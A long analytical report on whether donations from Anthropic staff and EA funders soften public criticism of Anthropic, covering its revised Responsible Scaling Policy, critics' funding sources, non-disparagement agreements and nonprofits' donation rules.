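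In the discussion that followed, someone about to start work at Open Philanthropy found it inconceivable that the funder would punish a whole institute for one paper. Open Philanthropy had supported Cremer's institute for years and had no record of grants to Kemp's, so it had no funding to cut there. MacAskill offered to fund further criticism. Cremer agreed that the scholars hadn't given good reasons for their fears, and said that dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff had, if anything, suggested the opposite. But Cremer thought the problem was that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding shared those fears and acted on them.

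This is the closest case in EA's history to the fund manager who guesses that donors would dislike a critic. The pressure on Cremer and Kemp was real even if Open Philanthropy was perfectly tolerant of criticism. They published the paper despite that pressure.

In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, Ozzie Gooen wrote that people seemed especially anxious about criticizing funders, since there were only a few and they appeared to agree about most things. Upsetting one could "feel like a lifetime ban" from senior jobs in the movement. Gooen had worked in funding and knew many of the funders personally, but still found them intimidating. He suspected that the people who could make the best criticisms mostly kept quiet, and that the loudest critics had less to lose and were often less well informed.

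One commenter agreed, and said they had spoken to many people who doubted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, but had decided it wasn't smart to say so. The commenter argued that funders may not notice this because the people around them mostly share their views and feel free to speak. But another commenter, who writes the blog *Ineffective Altruism*, which is critical of the movement, said that EAs kept inviting him to speak at their events and were more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to.

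Some people think critics' fear of retaliation is exaggerated. One commenter on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, about anonymous posting on the EA Forum, argued that people cite fear of professional retaliation because it sounds more respectable than fear of looking silly. The commenter thought EA organisations did retaliate to some extent, but no more than other white-collar employers. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* attributes most good-faith fears of losing funding to imposter syndrome. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, told a group of anonymous critics that applicants were much more likely to be turned down because their work didn't fit its goals than because of their opinions. But he could see why someone with only one possible funder would feel the need to be careful.

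These accounts show that some people were afraid, but not how many, or how much criticism went unwritten. *Criticism thread what things should OpenPhil improve on* noted how few specific complaints about Open Philanthropy appeared on the forum, which could mean that people were satisfied or that they were scared. Even an anonymous survey would have trouble finding out which. One former funder noted that a very specific complaint usually reveals which grant it is about, and so who wrote it.

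This precedent involves the most similar people and organisations, and one of the funders, Coefficient, is the same. But the complaints were about criticism of a grantmaker or the movement's ideas, not of a company where the donors work. Open Philanthropy's staff had no stock that would lose value if Cremer and Kemp were right, whereas many Anthropic donors will still own shares.

More donors could also make critics less afraid, since much of the anxiety Gooen described came from relying on a few funders who seemed to think alike. This effect would depend on Anthropic's staff choosing for themselves where to give instead of leaving the decisions to Coefficient or Longview.

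## Public criticism of Anthropic and who funds the critics

Many people whose pay comes from EA donors have criticised Anthropic in public, some very harshly. They are easiest to compare by their reactions to Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Many of them had understood the old policy as a promise to pause if the company's models became too dangerous, and the new policy contains no such promise.

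### What Anthropic changed

The first RSP, from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards before going further. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels and activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time.

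The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are fairly modest, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to explain, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

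In place of these commitments, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals. It has reported meeting at least one of these goals, nearly three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such gaps. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and Williams and Freund had warned that it would be "grading its own homework". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions to the policy between April and July.

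When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the old thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. It also said that US politics had turned against regulation, and that it might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments and other companies.

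Karnofsky (2026) made the argument more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equally drastic, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down like that on its own. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", a remark Futurism quoted.

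### Whether the old policy was a promise

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. The first version also let it loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, made that exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

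But the company's staff often described the policy as firmer than that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolding someone who had complained that it was unclear when the company would pause: "The conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear." Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy set out clear lines, and that he never claimed Anthropic wouldn't move them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company couldn't later back out of.

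Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, though he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The critics have the stronger argument, because Anthropic gained trust from people who thought it had made binding commitments, and it seems to have done little to correct them.

Some people had doubted the approach from the start. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, expected such policies to do more harm than good by default and wanted companies to use other industries' risk management methods instead. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised earlier changes to the policy while Anthropic was preparing to release its first model with ASL-3 protections.

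### Groups with money from Coefficient Giving

Williams and Freund published their analysis at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that has long received grants from Coefficient Giving. Their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", they wrote, but they became more positive after studying it. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never really expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed no company could reasonably slow down alone.

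The two authors told readers that they had changed their minds, gave their reasons and kept most of their complaints. A suspicious reader could attribute this softening to hopes of donations, but someone with no interest in Anthropic's money could easily have reached the same view. A participant in the discussion under Karnofsky's post was more enthusiastic than the two authors, calling the new approach "great".

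METR, which Bass says depends on the same donors as Coefficient, has also been fairly mild. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a METR staff member described part of its strategy as "boring and neutral and straightforward". METR also worked with Karnofsky in 2023 to develop the idea of RSPs. So it had at least two reasons unrelated to donations to be restrained about the new version.

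Other groups that Coefficient has funded were harsher. In May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with any access to the systems that process the company's models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has worked with Anthropic on research, said this might significantly reduce security.

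The Center for AI Safety received several million dollars from Coefficient in 2022 and 2023. It still signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, although it was the sort of group Anthropic's staff might have funded.

### Groups with money from an early Anthropic investor

Habryka's nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have both received large grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund's money has come mainly from Jaan Tallinn, so some of Anthropic's sharpest critics have had support from one of the company's early investors.

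Habryka thought that the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. He wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for everyone to pause, rather than pause merely because an old policy required it.

He also wrote that the employees who had defended the old policy had used it to gain acceptance for working at Anthropic, and that they were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars and often billions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty.

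Few others in the long discussion under Karnofsky's post mentioned anyone's finances. One commenter found that astonishing, because Dario Amodei was about to become a billionaire and Karnofsky would become one by marriage. Karnofsky has written on the EA Forum that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic, and that he wasn't claiming the conflict of interest had no effect on his views.

### Forum writers who named no funder

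Three long posts from 2025 made the broadest cases against Anthropic's leaders. None of the writers disclosed in the post who was paying them, so the posts can't be sorted by funder. The replies are more informative because several came from people with a stake in the company.

One of the three, an essay on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up the race to build powerful AI while claiming to make it safer. They had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then started a competing company. The author, who had supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, thought the safety community had been wrong to help the founders. He also criticised Anthropic's work with the US military and its lobbying against parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

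Tallinn replied in the comments that people often asked why he had invested in AI if it worried him, and he admitted that this was a fair criticism from some points of view. He defended the investment by saying that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere and that he could give away more when his investments did well. But he said he appreciated the essay and had voted for it. This is only one reply, but it is a good sign for critics who depend on him. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, said in the same discussion that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he didn't want to become biased in its favour in what he thought and said.

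An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 called the essay one-sided and said many of its factual claims were wrong. He had written down in advance what would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP. He had also promised himself that he wouldn't count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or to keep quiet. Employees rarely acknowledge so openly that money meant for charity could stop them from speaking out. After the RSP changed, a commenter asked him why the new version didn't count as a violation, and what would count if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome.

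Another post, this one on the EA Forum, called Anthropic untrustworthy and urged its employees to demand better governance or consider leaving. It said that Amodei had led early investors to believe that Anthropic wouldn't release models more capable than its competitors' best, but that the company later did. One of those investors was Moskovitz, so one of Anthropic's fiercest critics was relying on evidence from Coefficient's main funder. The critic also found that the 2023 RSP had committed the company to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic later removed this commitment without announcing it.

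The same post described a 2024 dispute over a much more direct restraint on criticism than any donation. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it and not to reveal that the agreements existed. After Habryka made this public, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce them. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called that a lie, and Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly barred him from mentioning it. In his reply, McCandlish also asked people to "keep up the pressure" on Anthropic and other developers.

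The remaining post concerned Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell's remarks to *Wired* about effective altruism. Its author did not object to them rejecting the label but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist agreed that the quotes were misleading. The employee wouldn't have said those things, but thought a journalist looking for damning remarks could make almost anyone look bad.

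Another commenter there was less interested in the remarks because of the money. The commenter estimated that people with EA views might own $5 billion to $30 billion of Anthropic stock, and it seemed more important that they use it well. Someone else pointed out that this hope was a conflict of interest. It could lead people in EA to go easy on Anthropic or be extra hard on OpenAI, and outsiders might reasonably discount what they said about either company. This is a rare public example of someone giving expected money as a reason to care less about a criticism, though the first commenter didn't hide one.

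### Critics who pay their own way or have other donors

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It has substantial funds of its own, mostly from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so it can rate AI companies without a grant from Coefficient or Anthropic's staff. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic a C+ overall.

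| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

No other company scored higher overall, but an A is worth 4 points, so even the best score was far from good. Anthropic had also received a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, before it changed the RSP. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarised the wider finding that the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models became more powerful.

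Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven independent experts did the grading. They also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", after reports that the US military had used Claude in its war on Iran.

These grades suggest that an EA-funded group isn't suspicious just for calling Anthropic the best of the AI companies, because reviewers for an institute with its own money came to the same conclusion. But one of the institute's co-founders is Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. He has written that the institute broadly shares his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, though he didn't say whether it owned any Anthropic stock.

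Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI laws, has had support from the Omidyar Network, a foundation outside EA. In October its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including the company's huge spending on computing power, the new RSP, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. In a long reply, Amodei said something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size "basically every day", and he praised Calvin's work.

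Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and two public statements better, but defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. He responded with his own list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including the stock it had put into the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic can't use the fund to silence a critic like Calvin, who hasn't asked for any of its money, but it is already citing the fund in its replies to critics.

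Zvi Mowshowitz, who earns money from newsletter subscribers, has been one of Anthropic's most persistent critics and also one of the quickest to praise it. He thanked Anthropic for admitting that it wouldn't keep its old commitments, then wrote that it had broken promises people had relied on. When Anthropic's head of federal affairs explained that the company's draft bill only turned existing proposals into legal language, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this missed what people had found wrong with the bill.

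Mowshowitz also promised that if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost to itself, he would publicly admit to having misjudged it. He may soon have to consider doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security work keep up. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes new laws. The pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training, and by 5 December it had been in place for less than a week. But it is a real concession to people who said in February that Anthropic would never hold anything back.

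PauseAI US relies mostly on individual donors. Its director accuses Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests. The group objects to much more than the new RSP, since it wants a halt to more powerful models.

Some of the harshest criticism has come from people whose money came from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" in a thread that had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Coxon had already left, but the colleagues who backed him could have had a lot of stock to lose.

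### How the critics compare

Criticism in the table below is rated mild if the critic questions a method or detail but accepts Anthropic's general approach. It is rated moderate if the critic finds serious fault with the company's safety work or honesty, and severe if the critic accuses the company of betraying the public's trust or calls for it to stop.

| Critic | Source of money | Judgement of Anthropic | Severity |
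|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Freund, GovAI | Coefficient Giving, among others | Losing the pause commitment is worrying, but honesty about it is better | Mild |
| METR | The same donors as Coefficient, according to Bass | Questioned a risk report's methods, agreed that the risk was low | Mild |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | A 2025 change may have significantly weakened security | Moderate |
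| Center for AI Safety | Past grants from Coefficient Giving, among others | Not a safe AI company | Severe |
| Oliver Habryka, Lightcone Infrastructure | Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others | Broke a promise and should stop building more powerful models | Severe |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors | The RSP was always empty | Severe |
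| Authors of the LessWrong essay and the EA Forum post on trust | Not disclosed | Sped up the AI race, misled its supporters | Severe |
| Author of the EA Forum post on ties to EA | Not disclosed | Dishonest about its connections | Moderate |
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly its own fortune | Best of nine companies, but only a C+ | Moderate |
| Nathan Calvin, Encode | Foundations, including the Omidyar Network | Nine complaints about its conduct | Moderate |
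| Mowshowitz | Newsletter subscribers | Broke promises, but deserves credit for admitting it | Severe |
| PauseAI US | Mostly individual donors | Should stop developing more powerful models | Severe |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly Anthropic and OpenAI salaries | Not acting responsibly | Severe |

These cases disprove the claim that groups with EA money have gone silent about Anthropic. They can't show how much more criticism there would have been without the prospect of donations, because the table includes only people who spoke and leaves out any group that dropped a report or never started one.

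Among the critics who did speak, funding source is a poor predictor of harshness. Coefficient has funded some of the harshest and some of the mildest. Most of the harsh critics agree with the milder ones about the facts of the new RSP, and mainly disagree with them about whether a careful company should be building this technology at all.

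## Claims that criticism has been withheld

Nobody seems to have publicly admitted to dropping or softening criticism of Anthropic to protect an expected donation. The closest case is an EA Forum commenter who said they cared less about Daniela Amodei's remarks because of how much Anthropic stock people with EA views might own.

People have made claims about why funders and critics behave as they do. It helps to distinguish what people report seeing or doing from what they infer about others' motives, and both from documents such as emails and contracts.

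### Accusations against funders

The most specific accusation comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. She wrote on the EA Forum in late 2025 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or a campaign goal. She said she now knew that its staff had lied to her because they served Anthropic's interests.

Elmore gave a first-hand account of what Open Philanthropy told her, but her explanation of its motive is inference, since she didn't say how she knew it. The motive isn't far-fetched, because Open Philanthropy's co-founder was already married to Anthropic's president and its main funder had invested in Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy's staff could also have thought a pause was unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that a funder may reject a group because it strongly opposes the group or because it thinks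 the group fell just short of deserving a grant.

Coefficient doesn't seem to have replied publicly. When Transformer repeated the accusation in March 2026, it also printed a statement from Coefficient, but the statement was about working with new donors.

PauseAI US projected a budget of $440,000 for the year, about a thousandth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. One modest grant could have doubled the group's size, so a refusal would have mattered even if the reason was innocent. But Elmore denied that her group was struggling for money and said it had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The latter's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, so PauseAI US is probably another opponent of the company that he has supported. Funding from other sources doesn't answer the charge against Open Philanthropy.

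Another claim is vaguer but closer to an allegation of muted criticism. A newcomer to AI safety wrote on LessWrong that a few people had complained to them that Open Philanthropy had made public advocacy for AI safety policies harder because of fears about the effect on Anthropic. This is second-hand testimony with no names, dates or examples. It would matter much more if one of those people described what they had wanted to say and who had discouraged them.

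Other claims are predictions that two commenters inferred from incentives, without describing a particular report or grant. The forum user who doubted that industry donors would fund their employers' opponents also warned that critics could portray the groups those donors do fund as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". In another discussion, someone argued that EA would never be truly hostile to the technology companies and billionaires it relied on for money and status. A reply defended this as a reasonable strategy, since people might otherwise ignore the movement.

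Elmore described leaving criticism unwritten herself, but not because of money. She had mostly stopped commenting on the EA Forum after its moderators reprimanded her, because she felt they were telling her not to make her case if it upset people. Several people who replied to her post objected to her tone and sweeping claims about EAs, including at least one who broadly supported her group's work.

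Influential people may also ignore critics. A longtime reader of the forum told the "Moloch" essay's author that similar posts had appeared about once a month since FTX collapsed. The reader said these posts usually got 20 to 50 upvotes, but powerful people in the movement almost never replied. If that is right, the forum tolerates this kind of criticism without anyone having to act on it.

### People who describe the conflict in themselves

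Several people with a possible stake in Anthropic have explained how they try to keep it from biasing them. The simplest approach is to avoid having a stake. Wei Dai turned down the chance to invest, but later clarified that his main reason was to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans or taking part in something he thought dangerous, not to avoid bias.

The Anthropic employee who wrote down what would make him resign has since said that some of these conditions are "hard", meaning that a particular event would be enough, such as the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. Others are "soft" and depend on his judgement at the time. His promise to disregard his pay and pledged donations matters mainly for these. He declined to publish the full list. Writing the conditions down in advance makes it harder for him to invent excuses later, but outsiders can't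 check whether he has kept to them.

Another employee, who has made a legally binding pledge of half their stock, thought the stock had very little effect on their decisions. When they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, they didn't notice themselves thinking about their shares. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk but considered other pressures much stronger, including their friends, a secure, high-status job and the appeal of being in the know. They guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views at least ten times as much as owning the stock.

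Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock lose value. In the post announcing his move there, he also said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. A commenter asked why he hadn't signed an open statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it was safe. Carlsmith replied that he was unsure about requiring public support and might still sign. Without that explanation, a suspicious reader could have taken his missing signature as self-censorship, even though several Anthropic employees had signed.

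These accounts are testimony about intentions and may be sincere but inaccurate. The people who gave them chose to discuss the problem in public, so they probably aren't typical of Anthropic's staff. All of the accounts concern employees or investors, whereas the worry about donations is mainly about people at nonprofits, who have written much less about their own temptations.

According to Shultz, the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research released an interview with a current Anthropic employee on 15 November 2026, four days before the listing. The employee, Tao Lin, works on the company's safeguards. In the passages quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"* (Wilkins, 2026), Lin predicted that almost everyone would lose any hope of finding work and put the chance of an AI takeover at under 50%. Lin did not mention donations or critics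 holding back in those passages.

Lin was at least willing to alarm the public just before Anthropic's stock began trading. But Wilkins thought this served Lin's interests, because frightening predictions make AI seem more powerful and could attract investors. People in the discussion of staff equity had anticipated that reaction. One thought a stockholder's warning might persuade colleagues, who would see that it went against the speaker's interests, but that outsiders would often dismiss it as marketing.

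### Non-disparagement agreements

The best-documented restraint on criticism of Anthropic came from the secret non-disparagement agreements that Oliver Habryka exposed in 2024. People who had seen or signed the agreements described them, and Anthropic acknowledged using non-disparagement terms, so this evidence is much stronger than any that donations have restrained criticism.

In his first reply, Sam McCandlish said the terms were routine in Anthropic's severance agreements and also appeared in some employment contracts outside the US. He said the company had never made vested stock (stock an employee has already earned) conditional on them. OpenAI's terms were harsher. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison (2024), reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose all their vested stock if they refused to sign a lifelong ban on criticising the company.

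Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June 2024, but its promise not to enforce old ones mentioned only people who raised safety concerns. Someone who had signed the terms asked whether Anthropic would still enforce them on other subjects. Anthropic released that person completely, but the person said its position on everyone else remained unclear. In a second statement, McCandlish said Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations under the agreements.

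The company also has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP. An employee said in 2024 that reports went to McCandlish, who was then in charge of the policy, or to Daniela Amodei on the board. A reader objected that someone worried about Dario Amodei might not want to report him to his sister, and the employee agreed to suggest another option. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that added channels and let staff ask informally about possible violations.

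These agreements could explain why some former employees, including any who now work at nonprofits, have stayed silent, but not why someone who never worked at Anthropic criticizes it only mildly. Even among former staff, they applied to a limited number of people, because companies usually offer severance only to those they dismiss, and one person who left in 2023 said he hadn't received such an agreement.

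### Other reasons to be mild

Many people criticize Anthropic only mildly because they agree with it. According to Mowshowitz, the company looks great to people who think AI's dangers are difficult but solvable with its methods, but those who think the problem is much harder see a grim outlook whichever company is ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong essay about Anthropic's founders gave another reason to support the company, arguing that if everyone worried about AI refused to help build it, the remaining researchers would care less about safety. The commenter doubted that a small delay was worth that.

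Some people may praise Anthropic mainly because they think its rivals are worse. Mowshowitz noted that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. The Future of Life Institute's C+ for Anthropic, the highest grade it gave, fits that view.

A more self-interested reason to withhold criticism is to keep access to the company. Evaluators need to test models, and researchers may want to work with a company's staff. Elmore accused EAs of rejecting a pause largely because they feared that supporting one would harm their reputation and access in the industry. Her claim is also an inference, but the pressure is plausible because a company can give or withdraw access long before anyone can sell their shares.

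Hopes of a job can also discourage criticism. An applicant who described Anthropic's hiring process in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) asked to remain anonymous for fear of losing future job opportunities, even though the subject was a fairly harmless interview question about putting the company's mission ahead of its share price. If someone is that careful about an interview question, others may well hesitate to criticize a possible employer's safety record. However, the applicant may also have been thinking of other employers, and the episode had nothing to do with donations.

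### Tests that could separate the explanations

No published study seems to have tested whether expected donations have softened criticism of Anthropic. The explanations lead to different predictions, so a study could rule some of them out.

| Reason for mildness | Comments on the same act by Anthropic and OpenAI | Groups that refuse donations from Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of donations | Milder about Anthropic | Harsher than groups that accept them |
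| Agreement with Anthropic's strategy | Milder where the act fits that strategy | Just as mild if they agree too |
| Need for access | Milder about whichever company provides it | Just as mild if they need access |
| Friendship or job hopes | Milder about the company where they have friends or want to work | Just as mild if they have similar ties |
| Non-disparagement terms | Former staff avoid criticising the company they left | No difference |
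| Belief that rivals are worse | Equally harsh about the act, but milder about Anthropic overall | Just as mild if they share the belief |

The 2024 agreements offer a good comparison because the news about Anthropic came soon after similar news about OpenAI. A fair critic could have been harsher on OpenAI because it threatened people's vested stock. But both companies had barred some former staff from mentioning the agreements. Condemning that secrecy at OpenAI while excusing it at Anthropic would have been a double standard, though friendship could explain it just as well as money could.

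To separate the effect of money from other causes, researchers could compare how different groups' criticism changed over time. Suppose readers who don't know who wrote each statement score its harshness from 0 to 10. Between 2025 and 2027, the scores of groups that accept donations from Anthropic's staff fall from 6 to 4 for statements about Anthropic and from 7 to 6 for statements about OpenAI, so their criticism of Anthropic has softened by one point more. If the same difference appears among groups that refuse such donations, something other than money probably caused it. Money becomes a more likely explanation if those groups show no difference. However, there may be only a dozen or so suitable groups, so one that sincerely changed its mind could alter the result.

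METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality, yet its public comments on Anthropic have been fairly mild. This suggests that organizations can be mild about Anthropic without hoping for gifts from its staff, though METR could still worry about its other funders.

Comparing a group before and after it receives a gift could easily mislead, because the group may have become milder months earlier, when it first hoped for the money, and because gifts from donor-advised funds can be anonymous. Researchers might learn more from rejections. A group that became harsher after losing any realistic hope of a grant might have been holding back, or might just be annoyed, and its earlier drafts could help show which. Researchers could also start collecting public statements now, before most employees can donate their shares.

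An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could write a fictional change to a safety policy, tell half the participants it came from Anthropic and the rest that it came from OpenAI, and ask everyone for a private score and a comment they would be willing to publish. A gap between the two would be direct evidence that participants were withholding criticism, and it would be more convincing if the gap were larger for Anthropic.

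### The "Moloch" essay's predictions

The "Moloch" essay predicted what would happen in the five years to March 2031 if the worry about capture was right. Money from Anthropic stock would supply a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, defined as more than 40%. Groups that had recommended binding limits on advanced AI would grow more slowly than the field's average. METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR found substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

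The author would accept being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. They called these conditions directional hypotheses rather than clean tests, and asked for better data on current funding.

Manifund's figures allow a rough estimate. If other funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year, the amount expected for 2026, Anthropic donors would have to give about $1.2 billion a year to pass 40% of the total. The middle estimate for 2028 is $1.1 billion, which would bring them to 37%. The first prediction could therefore plausibly come true, but that would show only that the field had come to depend on Anthropic money.

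The predictions about budgets would be better evidence about donor selection, especially if someone decided in advance which evaluators counted as aligned with Anthropic. The definition of industry money also needs settling, because Facebook's parent company builds AI too. How Dustin Moskovitz's donations are classified could therefore determine whether the field passes the 50% mark.

Many outcomes would fall between the two sets of predictions. For example, Anthropic money might reach 35% of the total while governments, for reasons unrelated to the company's critics, imposed no binding limits on it. Testing the predictions also would not reveal self-censorship, because an evaluator's budget could grow at the average rate while its managers removed every harsh sentence about Anthropic.

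## Disclosure and rules on accepting donations

Outsiders can often find out whose money a nonprofit accepts, even though they can't see what it cut from a report on Anthropic. The groups that judge AI companies have very different rules about which donations they accept. METR refuses donations from anyone employed by a leading AI company, while several other groups had no published rule on such gifts when Transformer compared them in March 2026.

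### Whose money the groups accept

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI companies' employees. In an earlier fundraising post on the EA Forum, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to such donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually much stricter. METR now says on its website that it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", a rule that also covers junior engineers, whom the March wording did not exclude.

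METR tightened its rule while the employees were getting richer, which is the opposite of what a group hoping for their money would do. With a budget of $20 million, it could have accepted almost $10 million from them under the old rule. It isn't clear when METR adopted the new wording, so the change may have had nothing to do with the listing.

METR also names many of its funders, including the Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, the Astralis Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list, which counts against Bass's claim that METR depends on a foundation with large holdings of Anthropic stock. The list doesn't disprove the claim, though, because it gives no amounts and ends with "many others". METR assigns information about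 its funding and its dealings with AI companies to one of six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It also accepts free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, accepts money from companies and discloses it. Its *Funders* page lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The page also gives the date and size of most donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the total from donations whose size is disclosed. Nearly half of Coefficient's money came in October 2026. An Anthropic employee who gave $60,000 wouldn't appear on the list, and the page sets no limit on such gifts. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor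 stocks, which could now include Anthropic's.

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch admits in *What is Epoch* that it disclosed this only to contributors who asked. Since that mistake, it has promised to tell all contributors about funding without being asked, and to name the funders of any benchmark it releases.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid consulting, accepts no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The limit would probably apply to a grant from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, but it doesn't mention employees. If FAR.AI had annual revenue of $20 million, it could accept at most $2 million from all AI developers combined, but could still accept $10 million from Anthropic's staff.

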